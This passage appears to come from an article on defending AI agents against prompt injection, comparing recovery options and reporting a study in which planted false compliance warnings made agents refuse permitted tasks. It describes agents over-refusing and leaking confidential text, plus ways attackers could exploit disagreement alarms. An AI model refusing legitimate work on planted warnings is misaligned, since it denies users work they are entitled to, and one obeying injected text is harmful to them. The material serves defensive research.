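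**Dropping the suspect segment** means rerunning the step without the segment that best explains the disagreement. The agent can continue if the remaining text is sufficient, but if the dropped segment was the only email with the supplier's account number, the agent can no longer pay the invoice. Ahad and colleagues similarly found that agents using AttriGuard usually recovered from correct blocks but not from wrong ones.

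**Voting** on the next action doesn't require identifying the manipulated segment, but most subsets must be clean and contain enough evidence. It may also correct few of the agent's ordinary mistakes. In Mehta's experiments, which involved no attacks, a majority vote over three runs raised accuracy by at most two percentage points, because the runs often made the same mistake. Accepting an answer only when all three runs agreed raised accuracy by 6 to 14 points for three of the four models, but left 38% to 46% of the questions unanswered.

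**Asking the user** suits payments and other actions that are hard to reverse. But if only one question in 54 concerns a real attack, users are likely to start approving requests without reading them. A useful question would show the account number and the email it came from, so the user could compare the number with the one on an earlier invoice.

### False warnings as an attack

An attacker may want the agent to stop. In *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, Xiao (2026) added a false notice to documents and other text that agents read. According to the notice, compliance rules forbade any action on the item, but the official records still allowed the action. Across 51 pairs of tasks, Xiao counted how often an agent completed the clean version but failed the version with the notice.

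| Model | Ordinary instructions | Instructions to put caution first |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22% | 65% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27% | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 86% |

Gemini completed 96% of the clean tasks under both sets of instructions, so the added caution did no visible harm unless someone had planted a warning.

Xiao also told agents to check a warning against official records or the content itself before abstaining, and labelled each source by how far the agent could trust it. On 15 document tasks with false warnings, Gemini's completion rate rose from 13% under the cautious instructions to 100%, and GPT-5.4's rose from 33% to 73%. On 16 publishing tasks, GPT-5.4's rate rose only from 31% to 38%. The experiment supplied correct trust labels, but a deployed system would have to work them out itself. The new instructions did not reliably protect confidential text: on seven publishing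 tasks, GPT-5.4 leaked it three times, compared with twice under ordinary instructions.

None of these agents used a subset test, but an agent that stopped at every alarm from one would give the same attacker another way to succeed. Suppose one of 20 emails contains a false warning, and the agent abstains whenever it reads that email. With subsets of five emails, the agent abstains in about a quarter of the runs and acts in the rest, so the test will probably detect the warning's influence. If the program then stops, the task still goes undone, as the attacker intended. The planted text doesn't have to change what the agent does with the full context, as long as it makes the outputs from the subsets disagree enough to set off the alarm.

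Dropping the email and continuing would defeat this attack, but a genuine legal hold mentioned in only one email would produce the same disagreement. The program therefore has to check a warning against a record the attacker cannot change before ignoring it.
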